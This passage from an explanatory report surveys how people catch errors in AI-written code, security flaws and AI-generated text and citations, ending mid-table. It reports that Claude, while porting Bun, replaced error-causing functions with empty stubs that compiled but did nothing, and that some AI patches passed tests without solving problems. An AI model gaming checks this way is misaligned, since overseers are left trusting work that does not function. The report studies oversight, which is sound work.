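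Knowing that an AI wrote the code can help people check and repair it. In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code Using IDE and Eye Tracking*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people to check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told only half of them where it came from. Those who were told performed better and searched more, but had a higher mental workload. Those who weren't told often didn't realise that an AI had written the code.

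Seeing the code run helps too. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied 17 people in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*. Those whose editor continuously displayed the values a program was computing were less likely to trust wrong code or distrust correct code. Both experiments were small, and the assistants of the time probably made more obvious mistakes than current ones do.

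Some developers no longer read the code. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews a style of programming in which the user describes what they want and judges the result by running it. One developer in the review ran about 100 coding agents at once without reading what they wrote. For someone who works like this, the false-acceptance rate depends entirely on which faults show up when the program runs.

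### Missing a fault, excusing it, and not recognising it as one

A reader may overlook a fault, and slower reading or a second reader can help. The experiments with planted bugs mostly measure this kind of miss. Participants know there is something to find, so they probably catch more bugs than they would in ordinary work, where a reviewer who has approved the last 30 changes without trouble has less reason to look hard.

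A reader may also see a fault and let it pass because they think it minor, expect someone to fix it later, or want to finish, as participants under time pressure did in *Looks Fine to Me*. To prevent this, a firm would have to change its deadlines or how it treats people who delay a release, because more skill at spotting faults would not help.

Finally, a reader may understand every line and still not know what the code was meant to do. In the earlier hotel example, the code can charge a guest for three nights instead of two even though its arithmetic is correct. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013), a study of code review at Microsoft, found that the main difficulty was understanding the change and the reasons for it.

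*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models. Respondents found syntax errors easy to identify, especially with an editor that checks code as they type. They found it hard to diagnose misunderstandings of the request, assumptions that nobody had confirmed, and unusual cases that the model had left out. Misunderstandings were also the hardest to fix, because the user often had to write a new prompt or rework much of the code by hand. The survey collected impressions and did not measure detection rates, but its results fit the earlier point that a check can fail because there is no specification to check against.

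### Patches that pass the tests

Experienced reviewers can also find problems that automated tests miss. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A problem counts as solved if the AI system's patch, a small set of changes to the code, passes a set of tests.

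METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for that figure, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

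Some of those patches did not fix the problem, or fixed it and broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The study doesn't give a detection rate, because maintainers could reject a patch for clumsy code alone, and nobody had independently established which patches were wrong. It does show that passing the tests was weak evidence that a patch was ready to use, and that competent readers objected to many patches for reasons the tests didn't cover. The objections also changed with newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches than 3.5 that passed the tests without properly solving the problem, while the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mainly in code quality.

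The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted, yet on average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being ready. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how much imperfection to tolerate, where two maintainers notice the same flaw but only one rejects the patch because of it.

How capable a model looks depends heavily on how its code is checked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on problems that take a person about 50 minutes when the tests judged its code, but on problems that take about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR is confident that the tests overstate the model's ability, but not about the exact numbers, because most of the benchmark's problems take a similar amount of time.

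The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after hearing objections. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the complaints. The models are also well behind current ones. Tests can also reject correct code, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that this may happen when a test was written for one particular change and the solution takes a different but valid approach. METR found this for only one of the 27 problems it checked, though it did not choose those at random.

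The human patches in this study changed about 17 lines on average. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader needs about five minutes to read that many. A million lines would take the same reader 5,000 hours, too long to review them the same way.

### Bun: a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, joined Anthropic when the company bought Bun in December 2025. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. In May 2026 Sumner had a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 translate the code into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The translation took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at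 Anthropic's public prices. The final pull request added 1,009,272 lines.

At Kemerer and Paulk's rate of 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,677 hours to read the original and about 5,046 hours to read the added lines. Sumner estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or about 6,000 hours if each works 2,000. By that estimate, reading the new code once would take 84% as long as writing it, so most of the user's advantage would disappear. A translation may be quicker to review than new code because the reviewer can compare it with the original, but that means reading both. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, enough to occupy 390 people reading 200 lines an hour.

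So Sumner relied mostly on other checks. At least two AI reviewers examined each piece of code, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which Claude worked through. The next check was Bun's existing tests, which suited the job unusually well because they were written in a third language, TypeScript, and could run against both the old program and the new one. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, after every test passed on all six platforms, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relays critics' claim that some tests had been changed so that the new version would pass. If that is right, the test results are weaker evidence that the new code works.

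Sumner also read many of the new files side by side with the old ones, but much of his checking focused on the process that produced the new files. He checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and he changed Claude's instructions when he saw a pattern of mistakes. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing, so he told the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds. Correcting the process this way can remove hundreds of similar faults at once, but it does little for a fault that occurs only once.

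### What turned up afterwards

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig always ran that line. The Rust equivalent runs during testing but is left out of the version that users receive. The file was therefore never added to the list in that version, and a feature for reloading web pages sometimes failed. A reader comparing the two programs line by line would miss the bug unless they knew about this difference.

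Another fault was easy to find. Bun keeps long filenames in blocks of memory that should hold 2,048 names each. Claude gave them room for 64 and left a comment saying that this was a placeholder until a later phase. Nobody corrected it in the later phase, so Bun could hold only 270,272 long filenames instead of about 8.4 million, which was too few for some real projects. The reviewers may have overlooked the comment or trusted that someone would deal with it.

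Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) described an outside report of a function that could leave supposedly safe code pointing at memory that was no longer valid. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 places where the code steps outside Rust's usual safety guarantees. Many of these came with the translation or with libraries in other languages. Such code isn't necessarily faulty, but the compiler can't guarantee that it's safe. The team also set up a program that runs around the clock, feeding random variations of input to the parsers that read code and data files in Bun. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 pull requests.

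There is also good evidence that the port worked. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used it since 17 June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. The software company Prisma ran the port in one of its cloud services and found that it behaved better than the last stable release, but said the translated code still needed review. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixed 128 reproducible bugs from the old one.

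None of this gives a false-acceptance rate. The 19 regressions are the ones that people had found by July, and nobody knows how many remained. The number of passing tests doesn't give the rate either, because Bun's developers wrote those tests for particular features and bugs rather than sampling at random from what users do. Later releases don't help much, because the 202 issues Bun fixed in version 1.4.1 include both old and new faults, and many projects fix that many without changing language. Sumner also works for the company that sells the model, although he describes the regressions in enough detail for other programmers to check them.

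Getting the code ready for general release took much longer than merging it. The first stable version, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. That release also added many features, so checking the port accounts for only part of the wait. Meanwhile, open pull requests from the project's bot rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, or about 67 a day, according to *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026). Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, put the project's total at more than 5,000 by mid-August. Both writers are critics of the rewrite, and some of the requests may be duplicates that nobody intends to merge. Still, the bot was proposing changes faster than the project was accepting or closing them.

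### Faults between distant parts of a program

Reading every line carefully would not have caught everything in Bun, because some faults come from how separate lines work together. For example, the booking system could lose a booking if one file checks that a room is free and another saves the booking, since two customers can both pass the check before either booking is saved. A reviewer who reads the two files on different days can approve both without noticing the problem, because each file is correct on its own.

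One of Bun's regressions involved its printing function, which replaces short markers in text, such as one that resets the colour, with terminal codes. The Zig version did this before inserting names into the text, and the Rust version did it afterwards. Elsewhere in the program, Bun printed package names as clickable links, and the code for a link ends in a backslash. The printing function misread the marker that came directly after the backslash and left a stray letter on the screen, so a package called "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr". A reader could have predicted this from the code only by thinking about link endings while reading the printing function.

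In *Object-Oriented Inspection in the Face of Delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000) report that many of the defects participants in an inspection experiment found hardest to detect were "delocalised". The information needed to recognise these defects was scattered through the software.

Limited working memory seems to be part of the reason reviewers miss defects. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 people, mostly professional developers, reviewed code changes with planted defects. Those who could hold more in mind at once tended to find more of the delocalised defects, which reviewers can spot only by connecting separate parts of the code, but memory capacity made almost no difference for other kinds. Participants also found a larger share of the defects in a small change than in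 larger ones.

The number of combinations of parts grows much faster than the code. The old version of Bun had 1,448 Zig files, which makes 1,047,628 pairs. Spending a minute on each pair would take about 17,460 hours, more than six times as long as reading every line once. Most pairs are unrelated, and programmers can find the related ones by following the calls from one function to the next. But two parts can also affect each other through shared data or timing, without either mentioning the other, and some faults arise only when three or more parts interact.

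A reviewer who sees only the changed lines has an even harder job, because part of the fault may be in code that nobody touched. In Sumner's examples of bugs caught before the merge, the AI reviewers saw only the changed lines. Tests that run the whole program avoid this problem for the situations they cover. Prisma advises reworking the translated code in pieces small enough for a person to reason about, and Baum and colleagues' results support smaller changes. But each division creates another boundary where someone has to check that the pieces work together.

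## Whether reviewers can find subtle security flaws

Security flaws are among the hardest errors for a code reviewer to catch. A program with such a flaw usually does everything its users ask, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the flaw. A program is secure only if it handles every possible input safely, and attackers search for inputs that it mishandles.

The fact that code works is weak evidence that it is secure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a benchmark in which AI models write the server side of web applications. About half of the programs that worked correctly were still open to attack.

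### A missing bounds check

A missing bounds check, where a program writes data into a block of memory without checking that it fits, is one of the best-known flaws. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from a student's shopping-list program. One function had to write text such as "2 * milk @ $1.50 ea" into a block of memory supplied by another part of the program. A line near the top of the file set the maximum length at 100 characters. The student submitted an AI assistant's suggestion, which copied in the whole item name, however long it was.

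The name "Milk" fits in the block of memory. If someone enters a 300-character name, the function writes past the end of the block and overwrites whatever the program stores there. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to crash the program or take control of it.

The function passed the basic tests. It would probably pass a million more that used the names of real groceries, since few of those names come near the limit. The 3/n bound would then correctly describe the risk from ordinary shoppers, but it wouldn't cover an attacker. Reading the function may not help much either, because every line does something sensible. To notice the missing check, the reviewer has to remember a limit set elsewhere in the file.

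Confirming the flaw is easy once someone has reported it. The reviewer runs the program with a tool that stops it when it writes outside its own memory, then enters a 300-character name. Finding such flaws took Sandoval and colleagues much longer. Three of them spent 22 hours each reading 58 students' programs and five written entirely by AI, a total of 66 person-hours, or about one per program. The students' programs averaged only about 265 lines. The researchers had considered automatic tools, but these missed too many flaws and raised too many false alarms.

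### Early experiments with AI assistants

Two experiments from 2022 are still widely cited, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to have an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The group with the assistant wrote secure answers less often on four of the five tasks.

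| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The results were mixed on the fifth task, in the programming language C. On every task, the people with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the others did.

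The folder task shows how a wrong answer can look right. The assistant often wrote code that checked whether a file's address began with "/safedir", the name of the permitted folder. The address "/safedir/../private" passes that check, but ".." means "go up one level", so it leads out of the folder. A user who tried one file inside the folder and one outside it would see the code accept the first and reject the second.

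Sandoval and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They randomly divided their 58 students into two equal groups and gave them two weeks to write the shopping-list program in C. The students with an AI assistant produced no more than 10% more severe flaws per line than the others. The researchers chose the 10% margin themselves, and the result was statistically significant for functions that compiled but narrowly missed significance for those that also passed the tests. Students in the AI group wrote about 60% of the code themselves, and that part contained 63% of the flaws, so the assistant's code was about as flawed as theirs.

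The two experiments may have reached different results mostly because their tasks differed. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in C, where beginners make many memory mistakes without help. Secure encryption depends more on choosing the right library and settings, and people who searched for these may have seen warnings that the assistant left out. Perry and colleagues' result is less certain than it appears in the table. The group without AI had only 14 people, and when the researchers pooled the tasks and allowed for experience, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

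A larger experiment with a later assistant found no significant harm. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, build a small website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. They asked everyone to pay attention to security and scored the working programs on five common weaknesses. The average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. The differences were not statistically significant. More experienced programmers scored somewhat better, but people who reported security experience did not.

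Gemini seemed to help most with well-known dangers. About 19% of the people who used it stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those who didn't. But whether or not people used Gemini or were told to think about security, more than 90% of the websites in each group had a flaw that could let another site send commands in a logged-in user's name.

These three experiments measured the security of the finished code, which depends on both how many flaws the assistant introduced and how many the user caught. A better assistant could raise the scores even if its users checked nothing.

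### How many security flaws reviewers catch

The clearest measurement of detection comes from before AI assistants were common. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) had 146 developers review a code change that contained a security flaw. Only 45% found it, which is similar to the older experiments, where code readers found half of ordinary faults. After the researchers told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability, another 14% of all participants found it, lowering the false-acceptance rate from 55% to 41%.

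The result depended heavily on which flaw a developer had to find. Some reviewed code open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a name. Others reviewed code that failed to check a quantity properly, which could let a customer order minus three items. Developers were seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection. Even after being warned to look for a security problem, developers still had to think of the attack themselves, and 91% of those who still found nothing had the quantity flaw.

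Professionals who program with AI may not look for security flaws at all. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 software engineers and watched 14 of them program with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant danger in the interview. Only two caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned, and one of them did so by asking the AI. Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants lead engineers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it, and that time pressure competes with this attention to security. The study was small and had no comparison group, so these engineers might have overlooked the same problems in a colleague's code.

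People can also accept a repair that only appears to work. Suppose a programmer tries to fix the folder function by rejecting every address that contains "..". This blocks the attack described above, but a link inside the folder can still point to a file outside it. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) call a patch like this a "fake fix", and they have designed an experiment to count them. Participants repair real vulnerabilities with and without AI, and can run visible tests as often as they like. After they submit a patch, hidden tests try other versions of the attack.

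In a pilot with eight PhD students, two of the 16 repairs made by hand were fake fixes, and none of the 16 made with AI were. The researchers expected the opposite, but the pilot was far too small to settle the question. They plan to repeat the experiment with 60 freelance developers.

### Flaws that a solver can prove

Most counts of flaws in AI-written code depend on someone's judgement or on a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) used scanners to compare more than 500,000 samples and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI-written code than in the human code, though a pattern that a scanner flags may be harmless.

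In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tried to prove that flaws in AI-written code were real. They collected 3,500 programs by giving each of seven AI models 500 requests for security-sensitive code. Their detection software first picked out risky lines. For some of these, it then wrote the conditions for an attack as a formula and passed it to Z3, a solver that determines whether any input satisfies the formula and, if so, returns one.

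Suppose a program has to store n whole numbers of 4 bytes each, so it reserves 4 × n bytes of memory. A 32-bit number can't exceed 2³² − 1, and anything larger wraps around to zero and continues from there. The solver looks for a value of n at which the result is too small, and finds n = 2³⁰ + 1:

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4

The program therefore reserves 4 bytes, enough for one number, and then tries to store more than a billion numbers there. A tester who tried only values of n between 1 and 1,000 would never see a problem.

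The software flagged 55.8% of the programs overall, ranging from 48.4% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% of those written by GPT-4o. The solver proved 1,055 individual findings. Some programs may have had more than one, so at most about 30% of the programs contained a proven flaw. The other findings are based on patterns. Blain and Noiseux also tried to exploit seven representative flaws and succeeded with six, including one that gave them every record in a test database.

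These proofs depend on the formula matching how the computer behaves, much as a Lean proof depends on its statement. Most modern computers would do the multiplication above with 64-bit numbers, where the same input doesn't wrap around. An attacker also needs some way to choose n. The rates also depend on which requests the researchers chose, since 87% of the integer arithmetic programs had a flaw but only 25% of the cryptography programs did. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the detection software, so independent replication would be valuable.

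They also ran six standard security tools on an earlier, smaller set of programs, and the tools missed 88 of the 90 flaws that the solver had proved. The comparison favours the researchers' software, because it includes only flaws which that software had already found. But it still shows that a clean report from an ordinary scanner is poor evidence that this kind of flaw is absent.

### Models that recognise their own flaws

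Blain and Noiseux then gave 89 of the programs with proven flaws back to the models that had written them for a security review. The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18. Asking for secure code at the start had much less effect, reducing the share of flawed programs from 64.8% to 60.8%. By contrast, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* reports that small changes to the prompt were the most effective remedy in an experiment with 360 runs.

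The models recognised many flaws that they had failed to avoid, which suggests that they have the kind of gap Song and colleagues studied. But all 89 programs were flawed, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Suppose the models reviewed 50 flawed and 50 sound programs and missed 21% of the flawed ones, so that about 11 flawed programs passed. If they also rejected 10% of the sound programs, 45 sound programs would pass, and about 20% of the accepted programs would be flawed. If they instead rejected 70% of the sound programs, only 15 would pass, and about 42% of the accepted programs would be flawed.

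Other tests of AI review give mixed results. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's review feature often missed serious flaws, including SQL injection, and commented mostly on minor matters such as style and spelling. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) reports that models' success at detecting and repairing security flaws rose from about 50% in October 2024 to 75–80% in September 2025.

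No human reviewers took part in Blain and Noiseux's experiment, so it doesn't show whether users can find the flaws themselves. A model's ability to recognise a flaw helps users only if they ask for a review, and none of the engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study did so in their first prompt. Users then have to decide which of the reported flaws are real. This is easy if the model provides an input that triggers the flaw, but harder if it only writes that an overflow "may be possible".

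### Old flaws in widely used software

AI systems have also found flaws that people had missed for more than a decade. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a computer over the network. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video.

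The FFmpeg flaw is another example of a limit that ordinary use never reaches. A video frame can be divided into slices, and FFmpeg kept a table of which slice each part of the picture belonged to. It used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so no slice ever had that number. But a frame in a specially made file could contain 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat the last slice as "no slice" and write outside the memory it had reserved. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the relevant line five million times without exposing the problem.

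Each of these flaws is a false acceptance that lasted many years in code that experts could freely read. They can't be used to calculate a false-acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many other flaws reviewers caught in the same period or how many remain. A program's age also doesn't show how often anyone read a particular line with an attack in mind. Anthropic chose which examples to publish, although the projects' developers could test the flaws themselves.

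Anthropic ran its model on OpenBSD about a thousand times in this search, which cost just under $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems. This supports the critic of Wentworth who suggested that AI could search for flaws and leave people to judge its reports, though doing so saves work only if most of the reports are worth reading.

### Reports of flaws that don't exist

Until January 2026, the developers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and many of the reports they received were wrong. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-written text. Only about 5% of the year's reports had identified a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

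Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. If three people spend half an hour on every report, the team spends 30 person-hours for each real vulnerability when 5% of reports are correct, compared with 10 when 15% are. AI wasn't responsible for all of this extra work, since most of the incorrect reports were not obviously AI-written.

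A false report of a security flaw can be hard to dismiss. If it gives no example of a harmful input, the developers have to satisfy themselves that no input could cause the problem it describes. A fluent report that names real functions in the program can therefore take hours to refute, though an AI system can write it in seconds.

Projects can shift the burden of proof back to the person reporting a flaw by requiring a working demonstration. The developers still have to confirm that the demonstration attacks their program and not a faulty imitation included with the report. They also have to decide whether a real crash is a security problem, since a user who can only crash their own copy of a program may harm nobody else.

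The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, partly to remove the incentive for careless reports. By April, Stenberg said that worthless reports had become less common, but many good ones were arriving and took him hours a day. In May he described a scan of curl with Claude Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team concluded that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

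## How well people check AI-written text and research claims

Readers can't test a paragraph by running it, as a curl developer can with a demonstration of an attack. To check a factual statement, they have to know the answer already or look it up, and most people look up only what they doubt. The number of errors they catch in AI-written text therefore depends on both how often they look things up and how well they judge what they find.

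### Detecting false statements

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 Americans each read nine AI-written answers to general-knowledge questions. Three answers were true, and the researchers had asked the models to make three slightly wrong and three badly wrong. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves.

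| Average accuracy rating | True answers | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated true answers only 0.32 points above slightly wrong ones. Search results roughly doubled that difference, but people still rated slightly wrong answers about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. About nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer, so a lack of information doesn't explain these high ratings. People who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher, which suggests that searching can make people less likely to doubt true answers.

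Confidence was a poor indicator of skill. Participants who said they enjoyed hard thinking were more confident in all their ratings, but they were better only at recognising the badly wrong answers.

The ratings can't be turned into a false-acceptance rate, because participants didn't have to accept or reject the answers. The researchers generated the answers in August 2024. The model made its errors on request, and these may differ from errors that survive training on human approval, which Wen and colleagues found harder to spot. People who saw search results thought less of the model, apparently because they noticed more of its mistakes, which gives developers an awkward incentive to leave search results out.

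People who can't check an AI's answer can still say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments with questions that were hard for people and likely to make the model invent something. Participants who could consult the model were less willing to say they didn't know, even when its advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate.

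### Whether people open the sources

Many AI systems now link to their sources, but few users follow the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses browsing records from a panel of Google users in 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in only 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since Google may show summaries more often when people need only a short answer, such as the number of grams in an ounce, and have little reason to read further.

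People also check few sources when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to question nine AI systems and assess the answers. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but opened only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. The percentages are rough because the study had only 12 students, and students who already knew an answer, such as why leaves change colour, didn't need a source.

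Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with help from a chatbot. The two most common patterns were consulting sources outside the chatbot for every question (82 people) and never consulting them (63 people). So if a firm's staff check half of what they use on average, some employees might check everything and others nothing.

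Measured checking rates also depend on how researchers count. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that 42% of 197 people checked at least one citation. This isn't directly comparable with 1% of visits, because each person saw about ten answers with citations and had to check only one citation to count towards the 42%. People who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. Some citations were chosen at random, and when people checked those, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Unchecked citations can therefore mislead people in ways a quick look would prevent.

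### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can direct a reader's attention to the passages most likely to be wrong. In a test at the consulting firm Accenture, 140 research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using ChatGPT's output, according to Fortune (2024). The output had varying amounts of highlighting to mark text as correct, possibly wrong or incomplete. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that highlighting made the summaries more accurate without significantly increasing the time they took. Moderate highlighting gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, according to MIT Sloan.

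The highlighting tool was hypothetical, and real ones make mistakes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a detector that looks for invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. In long texts, it caught about 70% of them and wrongly flagged about 10% of the genuine ones.

Suppose a long report contains 1,000 names, dates and citations, of which 50 are invented. At those rates, the detector flags 35 of the invented ones and 95 of the genuine ones. Looking up only the flagged items, at two minutes each, takes a little over four hours, compared with more than 33 hours for all 1,000. But 15 of the 870 unflagged items are also invented, and readers will miss all 15 if they assume that unflagged items have already been checked.

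A detector of this kind also isn't designed to catch faulty reasoning or text that misrepresents a real source.

### How researchers check AI answers

Academics have more practice than most people at checking sources, and good reasons to do it. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026), a team at City St George's, University of London, watched 16 researchers (11 doctoral students and five postdocs) spend half an hour using AI on their own work while thinking aloud. To avoid influencing them, the team didn't say beforehand that the study was about checking.

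Nine of the 16 said they didn't trust these systems, but what they checked depended on the task. They were most careful when looking for literature. When they asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they checked the points that seemed wrong. When they didn't know the paper, and so were less able to notice an error, they often accepted the summary unchecked.

One researcher looked up a quotation, found it was genuine, and accepted the next two without checking them. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One of the six saw that an answer named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it didn't matter. That may well have been a sensible use of time, because the same person did check where the paper's data came from, which was what they needed to know. Several others put off checking until they were ready to use the information in their writing.

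Even when people checked, the checks sometimes failed. Searching a paper for the chatbot's exact words often found nothing, because the chatbot had paraphrased. One researcher, working on a new topic with little literature, asked three times for sources and received invented references in perfect academic format. Several had to open papers to discover that the contents didn't fit their question, although the titles did. Another discarded a paper because a search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Visani Scozzi and colleagues didn't independently check every answer, so their study shows how errors get through but doesn't measure how many do.

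A text can also be misleading when all its statements are true. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the London School of Economics compared six reviews of research on food systems, a subject they know well. The same model, given the same instructions, wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review from papers it had chosen itself and a much more critical one from papers the researchers had chosen, though nobody had asked for either slant. The two selections overlapped by only 20%.

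Every version looked well informed at first, and the researchers found the gaps only on closer reading. Looking up each statement wouldn't have revealed what was missing. Lahlou and colleagues point out that noticing such gaps takes knowledge people get by reading the literature, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Their comparison is qualitative and was made by people judging their own field, and the low overlap doesn't show whose selection was better.

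### Invented citations

Checking that a cited work exists takes a minute and no expertise, yet invented citations still get past professionals. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, said it had found about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from NeurIPS 2025, the machine-learning conference. Each paper had already passed several reviewers.

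That is about 1% of the papers, and the results in those papers aren't necessarily wrong. The low rate helps explain why reviewers don't look up references. If a typical paper has 40 references and each takes a minute to look up, reviewers would need about 65 hours to find each affected paper. A computer can do the search quickly and leave people to confirm the few references it can't find. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result, but anyone can look up the references it listed.

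Courts have also missed invented citations. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge issued an order that relied on two court decisions that don't exist. One side's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order. The judge was the person best placed to catch the fake cases, but they came to light because the other side appealed. In June 2025, the state's court of appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, noting that most of the cases in the lawyer's brief on appeal were also invented or irrelevant.

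Sometimes nobody checks AI-written text. In 2025, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations or other false statements. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. More skilled reviewers would not have prevented either mistake, but requiring review before release might have.

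Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had reached several hundred entries by the end of 2025. These cases show that many lawyers and litigants don't check what they file, but they include only inventions that a judge or an opponent noticed, so they can't be used to count the invented citations that have gone unnoticed.

### Planted errors in peer review

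A whole paper is harder to check than a reference, and human reviewers missed most errors in papers long before AI could write them. The best evidence comes from medical journals, where researchers inserted errors into papers and counted how many the reviewers mentioned. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) did this in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, and Schroter and colleagues (2008) did it with three papers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*

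| Experiment | Errors inserted | Found by the average reviewer | Share found |
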